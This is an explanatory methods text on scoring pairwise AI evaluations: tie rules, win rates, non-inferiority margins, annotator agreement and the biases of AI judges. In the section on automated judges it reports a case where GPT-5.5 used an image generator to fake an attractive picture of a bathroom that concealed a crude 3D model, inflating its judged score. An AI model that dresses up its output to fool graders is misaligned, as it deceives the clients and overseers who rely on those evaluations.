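Two answers can tie because they are equally good, because both are bad, or because the judge can't tell which is better. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents that operate computers, lets judges record that both results are unacceptable, but its ratings treat this verdict as a tie. Two models that fail every hard prompt would tie on all of them. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, records a tie without any judgement when an AI judge's output is unreadable twice in a row.

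A tie between two models seems to be weak evidence that they are equally good. Tang and colleagues analyzed 106,000 votes and found that ties were almost as common between models with different ratings as between models with similar ones. Only the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps had slightly fewer ties. The type of question mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000. Leaving ties out when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes, ties included, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

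These effects are modest, but they suggest that ties often depend more on the question than on the models. A laboratory can therefore produce more ties by choosing easier prompts, just as the mostly easy questions in the third section made two models look alike.

The tie rate also depends on the judge and on how it evaluates answers. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), one small model called up to 92% of comparisons ties, while larger models declared fewer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs received identical scores. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it almost always preferred one, even though it could declare a tie.

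Instructions meant to make a judge fairer can create ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations or source labels. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 86% of the time. Telling the judges to ignore citations reduced this bias and made a tie the correct verdict.

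The researchers also built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Under the stricter instructions, the AI judges began to call such pairs ties, even though they still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time. A judge can therefore pass a simple accuracy check and still miss the moderate differences that matter for a parity claim. The researchers largely solved the problem by comparing versions of both answers rewritten without citation formatting.

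### Four ways to count the same verdicts

Suppose a laboratory compares its two models on 500 prompts, with one verdict per prompt, and the cheaper method wins 150, ties 180 and loses 170. The table shows four ways to turn these counts into a win rate.

| Treatment of ties | Cheaper method | Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 46.9% | 53.1% | When the judge has a preference, how often is it for this model? |
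| Split equally | 48.0% | 52.0% | Over all prompts, how do wins and losses balance? |
| Counted as success | 66.0% | 70.0% | How often is this model's answer at least as good? |
| Counted for neither | 30.0% | 34.0% | How often is this model's answer strictly better? |

Researchers currently use all four treatments of ties. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) drops ties and reports the tie rate separately, *CoArena* and *LaoBench* split them, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts them for neither side. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts a tie with a human expert as a success. The paper describes this rule as conservative about partial credit, although the rule gives every tie full credit.

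When ties count as successes, a method that loses to the reference can easily be mistaken for its equal. The new method's score of 66% is well above half, but the reference scores 70% by the same rule. The scores add up to 136% because both models get credit for the same 180 ties. A method that won 10% of prompts, tied 45% and lost 45% would be "at least as good" on 55% of prompts, although it lost more than four times as often as it won.

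For a parity test, the realistic choice is between dropping ties and splitting them. Let $w$, $t$ and $l$ be the shares of wins, ties and losses, and $N$ the number of prompts. With ties dropped, the win rate and its standard error are

$$c = \frac{w}{w+l}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{N(1-t)}}$$

With ties split, each tie scores one half, which gives

$$s = w + \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + t/4 - s^2}{N}}$$

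In the example, dropping ties gives a win rate of 46.9%, with a standard error of 2.79 points and a 95% interval from 41.4% to 52.3%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 48.0%, with a standard error of 1.79 points and a 95% interval from 44.5% to 51.5%.

If the laboratory only wanted to know whether the models differ, the choice would hardly matter, because both win rates are 1.12 standard errors below 50% (p = 0.26). Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties because they give no information about which model is better. By Lee's calculation, detecting a true preference of 56% with 90% power takes about 731 judgements, not counting ties, which is more than most comparisons in Chatbot Arena receive.

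### How the rule can change the verdict

The treatment of ties does matter in a parity test, because the margin moves the threshold away from 50%. Suppose the laboratory requires a win rate above 45%. If ties are split, the lower end of the 90% interval is 45.1% and the cheaper method just passes at the 5% level, but if ties are dropped, the lower end is 42.3% and the method fails.

The two ways of treating ties conflict more sharply when most verdicts are ties. In a second invented case, the cheaper method wins 40 prompts, ties 400 and loses 60. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 48.0%, with a 95% interval from 46.0% to 50.0%, so the method passes even at the regulators' stricter level. If ties are dropped, the win rate is 40.0%, with an interval from 30.4% to 49.6%, and the method clearly fails.

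The two win rates are related by

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{s - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 - t}$$

When 80% of comparisons are ties, dropping them multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by five. A threshold of 45% with ties split therefore corresponds to 25% with ties dropped, and a threshold of 45% with ties dropped corresponds to 49% with ties split. The verdicts conflicted because the same 45% threshold allowed a much larger loss with ties split than with ties dropped. If the laboratory converts the threshold, both rules give the same verdict in this case.

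The laboratory must therefore fix the tie rule together with the margin, before it sees any verdicts.

The tie rule also affects how many prompts the test needs. The table gives the number needed if the methods are equally good, with a threshold of 45%, a 5% error rate and 80% power.

| Tie rate | Prompts needed, ties split | Prompts needed, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 618 | 618 |
| 36% | 396 | 966 |
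| 80% | 124 | 3,090 |

Splitting ties makes parity easier to show when prompts are easy or judges are hesitant. That is acceptable if the prompts come from real use and the ties are genuine, because users would see no difference on those prompts either. For a company deciding whether to switch models, splitting ties on representative prompts is the better rule. For a general claim about two training methods, dropping ties gives some protection against a test padded with easy prompts, but it requires many more prompts. Either way, a laboratory should publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply the other rule.

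Medical statisticians face the same choice when they compare pairs of patients. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) describes two measures, the net benefit (wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs) and the win ratio (wins divided by losses). The net benefit is -4 points in both invented cases, while the win ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.67 as ties increase. A third measure, the win odds, counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, and equals 0.92 in both cases. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) notes that researchers generally prefer the win odds when ties are common.

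### Choosing a margin for a win rate

A margin on a win rate is easier to interpret as a number of prompts. If each tie counts as half a win for each method, a threshold of 45% allows the cheaper method's losses to exceed its wins by up to 10% of all prompts, or 50 in 500. If ties are dropped, the same threshold allows it to lose up to 55 of every 100 prompts that are not ties.

The laboratory can also base the margin on the reference's gain over the untreated baseline, but win rates don't add up as differences in accuracy do. The Bradley–Terry model offers a way round this. It gives each model a positive strength, $\pi$, and assumes that

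$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

The odds of winning are then the ratio of the two strengths, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the reference wins 73% of decided comparisons with the baseline, or odds of 2.70. A method that keeps half of this advantage on a logarithmic scale has odds of $\sqrt{2.70}$ = 1.64 of beating the baseline. Its odds of beating the reference are 1/1.64, so it would win 38% of their decided comparisons.

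Preserving half of the gain therefore gives a much looser threshold than 45%, which would preserve about 80% of it. A cautious laboratory would start from the lower confidence limit of the 73%, which tightens the threshold. It should also compare the cheaper method with the baseline directly, because judges' preferences may not follow the model. Judges might, for example, prefer the reference for its accuracy in one comparison and the baseline for its brevity in another.

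### Models that include ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two older extensions that do. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference in quality is below a threshold. The probability that A wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \kappa\,\pi_B}$$

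where $\kappa \geq 1$ and a larger $\kappa$ means more ties. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

The probability that A wins has the same denominator, with $\pi_A$ as the numerator, so the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which uses both models in preference training, points out that Rao and Kupper's model lacks this property.

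Once fitted, each model gives the win rate that A would have if the judge always had to choose. These are the results for the cheaper method in the two invented cases:

| Wins, ties, losses | Ties split | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 180, 170 | 48.0% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| 40, 400, 60 | 48.0% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Davidson's model gives the same result as dropping ties, and Rao and Kupper's gives a result between those from dropping ties and splitting them. When only two AI models are compared, neither method adds any information, because each has two parameters and reproduces the observed shares of wins, ties and losses exactly. Choosing one therefore amounts to choosing a tie rule.

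They are more useful for ranking many AI models that have not all been compared directly. Even then, a single tie parameter may not be enough. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the two models to Chatbot Arena data, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots reduced these errors about a hundredfold. The two older models may fit poorly partly because they assume that ties become more likely as two chatbots get closer in strength. Tang and colleagues found little sign of this in the votes.

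### How LIMA's headline counted ties

The headline result of *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts ties as successes. LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. The abstract reports that LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to those of Google's Bard in 58%, and to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

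The table gives the full results in percent. The last three columns follow from the first three.

| Opponent | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | LIMA equal or preferred | Opponent equal or preferred | LIMA, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 82 | 30.5 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 76 | 35.0 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 67 | 45.5 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 56 | 54.5 |
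| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 47 | 63.5 |

The workers preferred Bard more often than LIMA, although the 58% figure could suggest otherwise. They preferred GPT-4 more than three times as often as LIMA. Zhou and colleagues published all these figures and acknowledged that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard, so a careful reader could avoid being misled by the headline percentages.

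The comparison with DaVinci003 is the best evidence for the paper's claim that a small set of examples can replace much more expensive training. With one verdict per prompt and each tie counted as half a win, the 95% interval for LIMA's win rate is about 49.5% to 59.5%. LIMA would have passed a 45% threshold fixed in advance, although its lead is not quite significant (p = 0.08). Against Bard, the interval is about 41% to 50%, so LIMA would have failed the same test. Even the DaVinci003 result compares two finished models with different starting points, so it can't isolate the effect of the training method.

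The instructions also affected the number of ties, because workers could say that neither answer was "significantly better" even when they slightly preferred one. If one model's answers were slightly worse on all 500 prompts, a judge following this instruction could declare 500 ties, and the model would pass any parity test that splits ties. Arena-Hard, an automatic test whose instructions appear in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), reduces this risk by offering "slightly better" as a separate verdict from a tie. Some clinical researchers specify how large a difference still counts as a tie. *An IPCW Adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials Incorporating Equivalence Margins* (2025) treats two patients' times to an event as tied if they differ by no more than a stated amount.

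### "At least as good" as a measure of success

Counting ties as successes is reasonable when the question is whether a piece of work is good enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product or editing a video, that human professionals had already completed. Evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and judged it unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as good as the professional's, or better. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects judged as good or better by a majority of three evaluators.

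The researchers explicitly defined this measure as the probability of a win or a tie. It suits a client who needs acceptable work and gains little if the work is better than the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's launch, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 41.3% for that model in November 2026.

That score is a large advance but not parity, because the professional's work was better on 58.7% of projects. If each tie counted as half a win, the model's win rate would be between 20.7% (if all its successes were ties) and 41.3% (if all were wins). Even an automation rate above 50% would not establish parity, because professionals scored by the same rule would also get credit for every tie and could still score higher.

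Replacing human evaluators with an AI judge can inflate such a score. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers adjusted an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. Its scores for two newer models were still far too high: 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen that the actual 3D model was crude. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it might help a laboratory choose between candidates, but its scores could not support a claim that AI work is as good as a professional's.

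### Answer order, forced choices and length

AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. Researchers usually run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and then have to decide how to score it if the verdict changes. *MM-LIMA* (2023), which tested a model that answers questions about images, counted a win in one order and a loss in the other as a tie. It reported 26 wins, 18 ties and 16 losses on 60 questions, so some of the 18 ties may have been cases where the verdict changed when the answers were swapped.

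A judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties under this rule. The split win rate would be 50%, with a standard error of zero, and the cheaper method would pass with any margin. Real judges can also produce many ties this way. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two search results was more relevant, and between 24% and 45% of verdicts changed with the order. One judge, Gemma, chose the right result in both orders for 50% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 6%. Its choice changed with the order for the other 44%, which were false ties because one result in each pair was more relevant.

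If order alone decides a share $b$ of the verdicts, swapping the answers removes the bias towards either model but shrinks the difference between them:

$$s_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - b)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $b$ = 0.44, a true win rate of 42% would appear as 45.5%, above a 45% threshold. Showing each pair once in random order shrinks the win rate toward 50% by the same amount. The laboratory should therefore report how often the two orders agree, as *mimeo* (2026) does. If agreement is low, the laboratory needs a better judge, because adding prompts would not correct the shrinkage.

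Another approach is to forbid ties. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reads an AI judge's choice from the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts, which leaves ties in only 0.15% of judgements. A forced choice can reveal slight preferences that a tie would hide, but it adds noise when the judge has no preference. In the first invented case, random choices on the 180 tied prompts would leave the expected win rate at 48.0% but raise the standard error from 1.79 to 2.23 points.

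But an AI judge's guesses are unlikely to be random. If some irrelevant feature led the judge to choose the cheaper method on 120 of the 180 tied prompts, that method's win rate would rise to 54.0%, with a 95% interval from 49.6% to 58.4%. A method that had looked slightly worse would then easily pass the non-inferiority test.

Length is one such feature. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on AlpacaEval, another automatic test, which found that AI judges reward longer answers unless researchers correct for length. This preference may have affected a later challenge to LIMA. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* compared a model trained on the 1,000 longest examples from an existing dataset of 52,000 with a model trained on LIMA's examples. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest examples in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA version in 28.3%, and called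 25.4% ties. Long examples may teach a model to give fuller, better answers, or just longer ones that the judge prefers.

A laboratory can check whether longer answers win more often by comparing win rates on prompts where the cheaper method's answer is longer and prompts where it is shorter. Suppose the method wins 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and its answer is longer on 70% of prompts. Its overall win rate is 54%, but it would be 50% if each model gave the longer answer equally often. Extra detail can be useful, so the adjusted figure is not always the right one. If the laboratory wants to claim that the methods are equal apart from length, it should specify in advance that the adjusted figure is its main result.

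### Several judgements of one prompt

Laboratories often collect several verdicts on each pair of answers to reduce the effect of judges' random errors. The verdicts on one prompt form a cluster, as questions about the same passage do. In the first invented case, with ties split, treating three verdicts per prompt as independent would reduce the standard error from 1.79 to 1.03 points. If the verdicts on a prompt had a correlation of 0.6, the correct figure would be $1.03 \times \sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.6}$ = 1.53 points.

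The simplest solution is to give each prompt one score. *CoArena* counts each comparison once, using the judges' consensus, however many people judged it. *mimeo* averages the verdicts from the two answer orders, so one win and one tie score 0.75. Averaging keeps more information than a majority vote, which turns two ties and a loss into a tie. The laboratory can then compute the standard error from the 500 scores, or resample whole prompts with all their verdicts. More judges per prompt can't remove the variation between prompts, so once the judges are reasonably consistent, the budget is usually better spent on new prompts.

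## When annotators disagree

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often choose different winners. If they disagree because judges make mistakes, the mistakes push the measured win rate towards 50%, which makes a worse method look closer to the reference than it is. But if they disagree because people want different things from a model, a win rate near 50% may describe users' preferences accurately. The two cases need different analyses, so a laboratory has to find out why its annotators disagree.

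### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two judges who toss coins agree half the time, and two who each pick the reference at random 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often each judge gives each verdict,

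$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if the judges choose each model half the time, but only 0.17 if both choose the reference 90% of the time. A weighted version penalises opposite verdicts more heavily than verdicts that differ only in strength.

Kappa compares two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges, even if each has rated only some of the items:

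$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

### How often people agree about AI answers

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

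Published preference datasets can show much higher agreement than the original annotations did. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement was low at first, and that removing unreliable annotators and keeping only the three most similar annotations of each answer raised the weighted kappa for helpfulness to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons. That dataset also keeps only the three most similar verdicts on each comparison, and it excludes comparisons on which even those three differed widely.

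This selection can produce agreement even when judges choose at random. If five judges toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always agree, so keeping the three most similar verdicts gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker in the real dataset, which has six grades of preference and three to five judges per comparison. Filtering may well produce better training data, but a kappa computed afterwards doesn't indicate how often a single judge is wrong.

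Other studies report lower agreement. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, above the 60% to 75% that the paper gives for comparison. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI work with that of professionals, experts agreed 71% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.28 on a sample from MultiPref, and values below 0.2 on most of its datasets of preferences between AI outputs.

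People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 59% for comparisons where they had originally called one answer only slightly better.

Agreement is far higher when annotators check facts. In *MKA* (2026), human graders agreed 99.8% of the time when checking objective requirements, such as whether a computed value was correct. Low agreement on preferences is therefore not necessarily due to careless work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that when most comparisons are close calls, careful and careless annotators produce data that look statistically similar.

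### How mistaken verdicts hide a loss

Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, that there are no ties, and that every judge independently picks the better answer with probability $q$. Let $w$ be the cheaper method's true win rate, the share of prompts on which its answer is better. It wins a verdict if its answer is better and the judge is right, or if its answer is worse and the judge is wrong:

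$$w_{\text{observed}} = qw + (1-q)(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The distance from 50% shrinks by the factor $2q-1$, just as random scoring errors shrink a difference in accuracy.

A laboratory cannot observe $q$ directly, but it can measure how often judges agree. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

It follows that $2a - 1 = (2q-1)^2$, so the shrinking factor is $\sqrt{2a-1}$. When each model wins about half the verdicts, chance agreement is 50% and $2a-1$ is Cohen's kappa, so the factor is roughly the square root of kappa.

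| Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of each judge | Shrinking factor | A true win rate of 40% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | 65% | 0.30 | 47.0% |
| 60% | 72% | 0.45 | 45.5% |
| 71% | 82% | 0.65 | 43.5% |
| 80% | 89% | 0.77 | 42.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.89 | 41.1% |

In an invented case from the first row, the cheaper method's true win rate is 40%, the laboratory requires more than 45%, and each judge is right 65% of the time. The expected measured win rate is 47%. With 3,000 comparisons, the 95% interval is about 45.2% to 48.8%, so the method passes even at the regulators' stricter level, although it should fail.

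More prompts make the wrong verdict more likely. With 300 comparisons, this method would pass about 10% of the time, because the interval would usually be too wide. With 3,000 it would pass 59% of the time, and with 10,000 about 98%.

The same thing happens in medical trials. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that when doctors misclassify patients' responses equally often in both groups, the measured effect moves towards zero. Hiding which treatment each patient received does not prevent this. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* points out that an assessor who favours the new drug can help it pass by reporting similar outcomes for everyone, even without knowing who received it.

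### Remedies and their cost

The laboratory can shrink the margin by the same factor as the win rate. In the invented case, the margin falls from 5 points to 1.5 and the threshold rises from 45% to 48.5%, so the method correctly fails. The required number of prompts grows by the inverse square of the factor, about 11 here. For 80% power at the 5% level, an equally good method would need about 6,870 prompts, instead of 618 with perfect judges.

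This requires a good estimate of agreement. If two judges rate the same 500 pairs and agree on 54.5% of them, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from 50.1% to 58.9%, and the shrinking factor could be from 0.05 to 0.42. With 5,000 pairs and the same rate of agreement, the factor's range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.34. A cautious laboratory would use the lower limit.

A margin set to preserve part of the reference's gain over the untreated baseline partly corrects for judges' mistakes, because the same judges' mistakes also shrink the measured gain. If the reference truly beats the baseline on 73% of prompts, judges who are right 65% of the time would prefer it on about 57%. But judges are likely to make fewer mistakes when comparing the reference with the baseline, because those two usually differ more than the two trained methods do, so the margin would shrink too little.

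A majority vote of five judges is more reliable than a single judge's verdict. If each judge is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 76% of the time and the factor rises from 0.30 to 0.53. The true win rate of 40% then appears as 44.7%, just below the original threshold. With the margin shrunk to match, the test needs about 2,200 prompts, or 11,000 verdicts. Single judges would need more prompts but fewer verdicts, so a majority vote suits a laboratory that is short of suitable prompts. Reaching 90% accuracy would take 17 judges per prompt.

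Experts who are right 85% of the time would need to judge about 1,260 prompts, so they cost less overall than less accurate judges unless each verdict costs more than about five times as much. On long tasks, expert verdicts may cost far more than that. In *GDPval*, an expert review of one AI result took 109 minutes on average and cost $86, so 1,260 reviews would cost about $108,000. The MultiPref experts show why the laboratory should also measure experts' agreement instead of assuming that it is high.

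### When the simple model is wrong

The model assumes that judges are equally accurate on every pair. In practice, answers of similar quality are probably harder to compare. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes as the two answers get closer in quality.

Suppose judges are always right on half of the pairs and guess on the rest. They agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula gives a factor of 0.71. If the cheaper method's true win rate is 40% on both halves, the real factor is 0.5 and the observed win rate is 45%, not the 42.9% the formula predicts, so the formula understates the shrinkage. But if the method wins 30% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones, its true win rate is still 40%, and so is the observed one, because guessing does not change a rate that is already 50%. The amount of shrinkage depends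 on whether the losses fall on clear or close pairs, which can't be determined from the overall agreement rate.

Judges can also make the same mistakes, as the crowd workers did in the study of models that imitated ChatGPT. Shared mistakes raise agreement and make judges look more accurate than they are, and a majority vote does not remove those mistakes.

Jha provides some evidence of how much groups of judges can differ. In 2,885 MultiPref comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Across all comparisons, replacing expert verdicts with crowd verdicts changed six models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but a shift of 2 or 3 points could decide a parity test with a 5-point margin.

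### When people want different things

On one view, disagreement is measurement error, because each pair has a better answer. The laboratory should therefore estimate how often the cheaper method produces the better answer, using the majority verdict on each pair and correcting for shrinkage.

Annotators may disagree because neither answer is better for everyone. One user wants a short reply and another wants a detailed one, and both judge correctly by their own standards. If so, the laboratory should estimate how often a typical user prefers the cheaper method. An observed win rate of 47% would need no correction for annotator error, and adjusting it to 40% would exaggerate the cheaper method's disadvantage.

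A majority vote is harmful in this case. Suppose on every prompt, 40% of users prefer the cheaper method's answer. A majority of five randomly chosen users would prefer it only 32% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel would almost never prefer it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

If tastes differ, the test needs enough annotators as well as enough prompts, and the annotators should resemble the model's users. Suppose ten annotators supply 300 verdicts each, for a total of 3,000. If verdicts from the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all the verdicts were independent. A win rate of 50% can also result from two groups with opposite preferences, so the laboratory should report results separately for any group it has reason to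 think might be worse off.

Asking the same people to judge some pairs again helps separate the two explanations. If they repeat their own verdicts 95% of the time but agree with each other only 55% of the time, random mistakes cannot explain most of the disagreement. If both figures are near 55%, the verdicts are mostly noise. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests noise can be considerable, although with 75 comparisons the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

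Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide verdicts further. Some annotators have no preference and answer because the task requires it. Others form a weak preference on the spot, which a change of wording can reverse. Both groups answer inconsistently when asked the same question again. Genuine preferences are more stable, but so are the verdicts of people who understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently. The way to resolve their disagreement is to clarify the question rather than to model different tastes.

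In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and tended in particular directions. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Most comparisons probably involve both annotator mistakes and differences in taste. A laboratory that cannot separate them should use the stricter threshold, 48.5% in the invented example, because a method that passes it also passes the 45% threshold. The laboratory should also publish the uncorrected win rate, which is the better estimate if annotators disagree mostly because of taste.

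### Consistent but biased AI judges

AI annotators often agree more than people do. In *TaP*, agreement between AI annotators was consistently above 90%. The formula, which assumes independent mistakes, would put each annotator's accuracy at about 95%. But language models learn from similar data and may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

A judge can also be more accurate when one method wins than when the other does. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge is right when the cheaper method's answer is better, and $q_0$ the probability that it is right when the reference's answer is better. Then

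$$w_{\text{observed}} = q_1 w + (1 - q_0)(1 - w)$$

If $q_1$ is 85% and $q_0$ is 65%, a true win rate of 40% appears as 55%. Random mistakes can only move a win rate towards 50%, but a bias like this can make the worse method look better. Asking the judge again would not reveal this bias, because the judge might give the same verdicts.

This is a particular danger when the cheaper method trains on AI feedback. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. A model trained on one AI judge's feedback will tend to score well with that judge, even where the judge is wrong. Lee, Phatale and colleagues avoided this problem by using human raters when they compared AI feedback with human feedback. A lab that has to use an AI judge should at least choose one made by a different developer from the model that supplied the feedback, although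 the two may still share some preferences.

Small changes to the set-up can also change an AI judge's verdicts. Jha gave one judge the same prompt but asked for the verdict either in a structured format or as a single number. The two versions agreed on only 47% of 500 items, and nearly all the reversals went in the same direction. Scores on a long scale can be less precise than they look. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores distinguished only three levels of human-judged quality.

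Whether an AI judge "agrees with humans" also depends on which humans it is compared with. All three AI judges in Jha's study agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace people

Anyone who replaces human judges with an AI judge is also claiming that the two are comparable, and researchers have designed equivalence and non-inferiority tests for this claim. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each human annotator in turn with GPT-4o mini and measured how much Krippendorff's alpha changed. They applied TOST, with a margin based on the difference in alpha between two groups of people. As a control, they also replaced human annotators' labels with random ones.

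| Dataset | Margin | Alpha, people only | Alpha with AI | Alpha with random labels | TOST p, AI | TOST p, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.004 | 0.505 |
| PolitiFact (truth of political statements) | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.092 |

The AI passed the test on film ratings and failed it on political statements. He et al. conclude that AI is a better substitute for people in rating preferences than in tasks that require knowledge. The random-label control casts doubt on the result for political statements. Random labels lowered alpha on PolitiFact by only 0.008, far less than the margin, and came closer to passing than the AI did. People agreed so little, and the group of 43 was so large, that replacing one person with a random number generator barely changed alpha, so the test could not have distinguished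 a good judge from a useless one on PolitiFact.

The p-values also need caution because the test treats each bootstrap resample as an observation. Running more resamples can therefore lower the p-value without any new data. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a non-inferiority test instead. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and has four steps:

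1. Leave out one annotator, and for each item compare how well that person and the AI match the remaining annotators.
2. Compute the share of items on which the AI matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the AI does.
3. Test whether the AI's share exceeds the person's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correct for multiple tests, and accept the AI if it passes against at least half of them.

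Suppose the AI is compared with one annotator on 100 items, with ties counted for both. The AI does at least as well as the annotator on 85 items, and the annotator does at least as well as the AI on 80. With a margin of 10 points, the AI passes against this annotator, with a p-value below 0.01. In the paper's experiments, at least one of six AI models passed on nine of ten datasets.

The margin in this test deliberately allows the AI to be a somewhat worse judge because it is cheaper. That is reasonable when choosing a judge, but the AI's extra mistakes will further shrink the measured differences between training methods.

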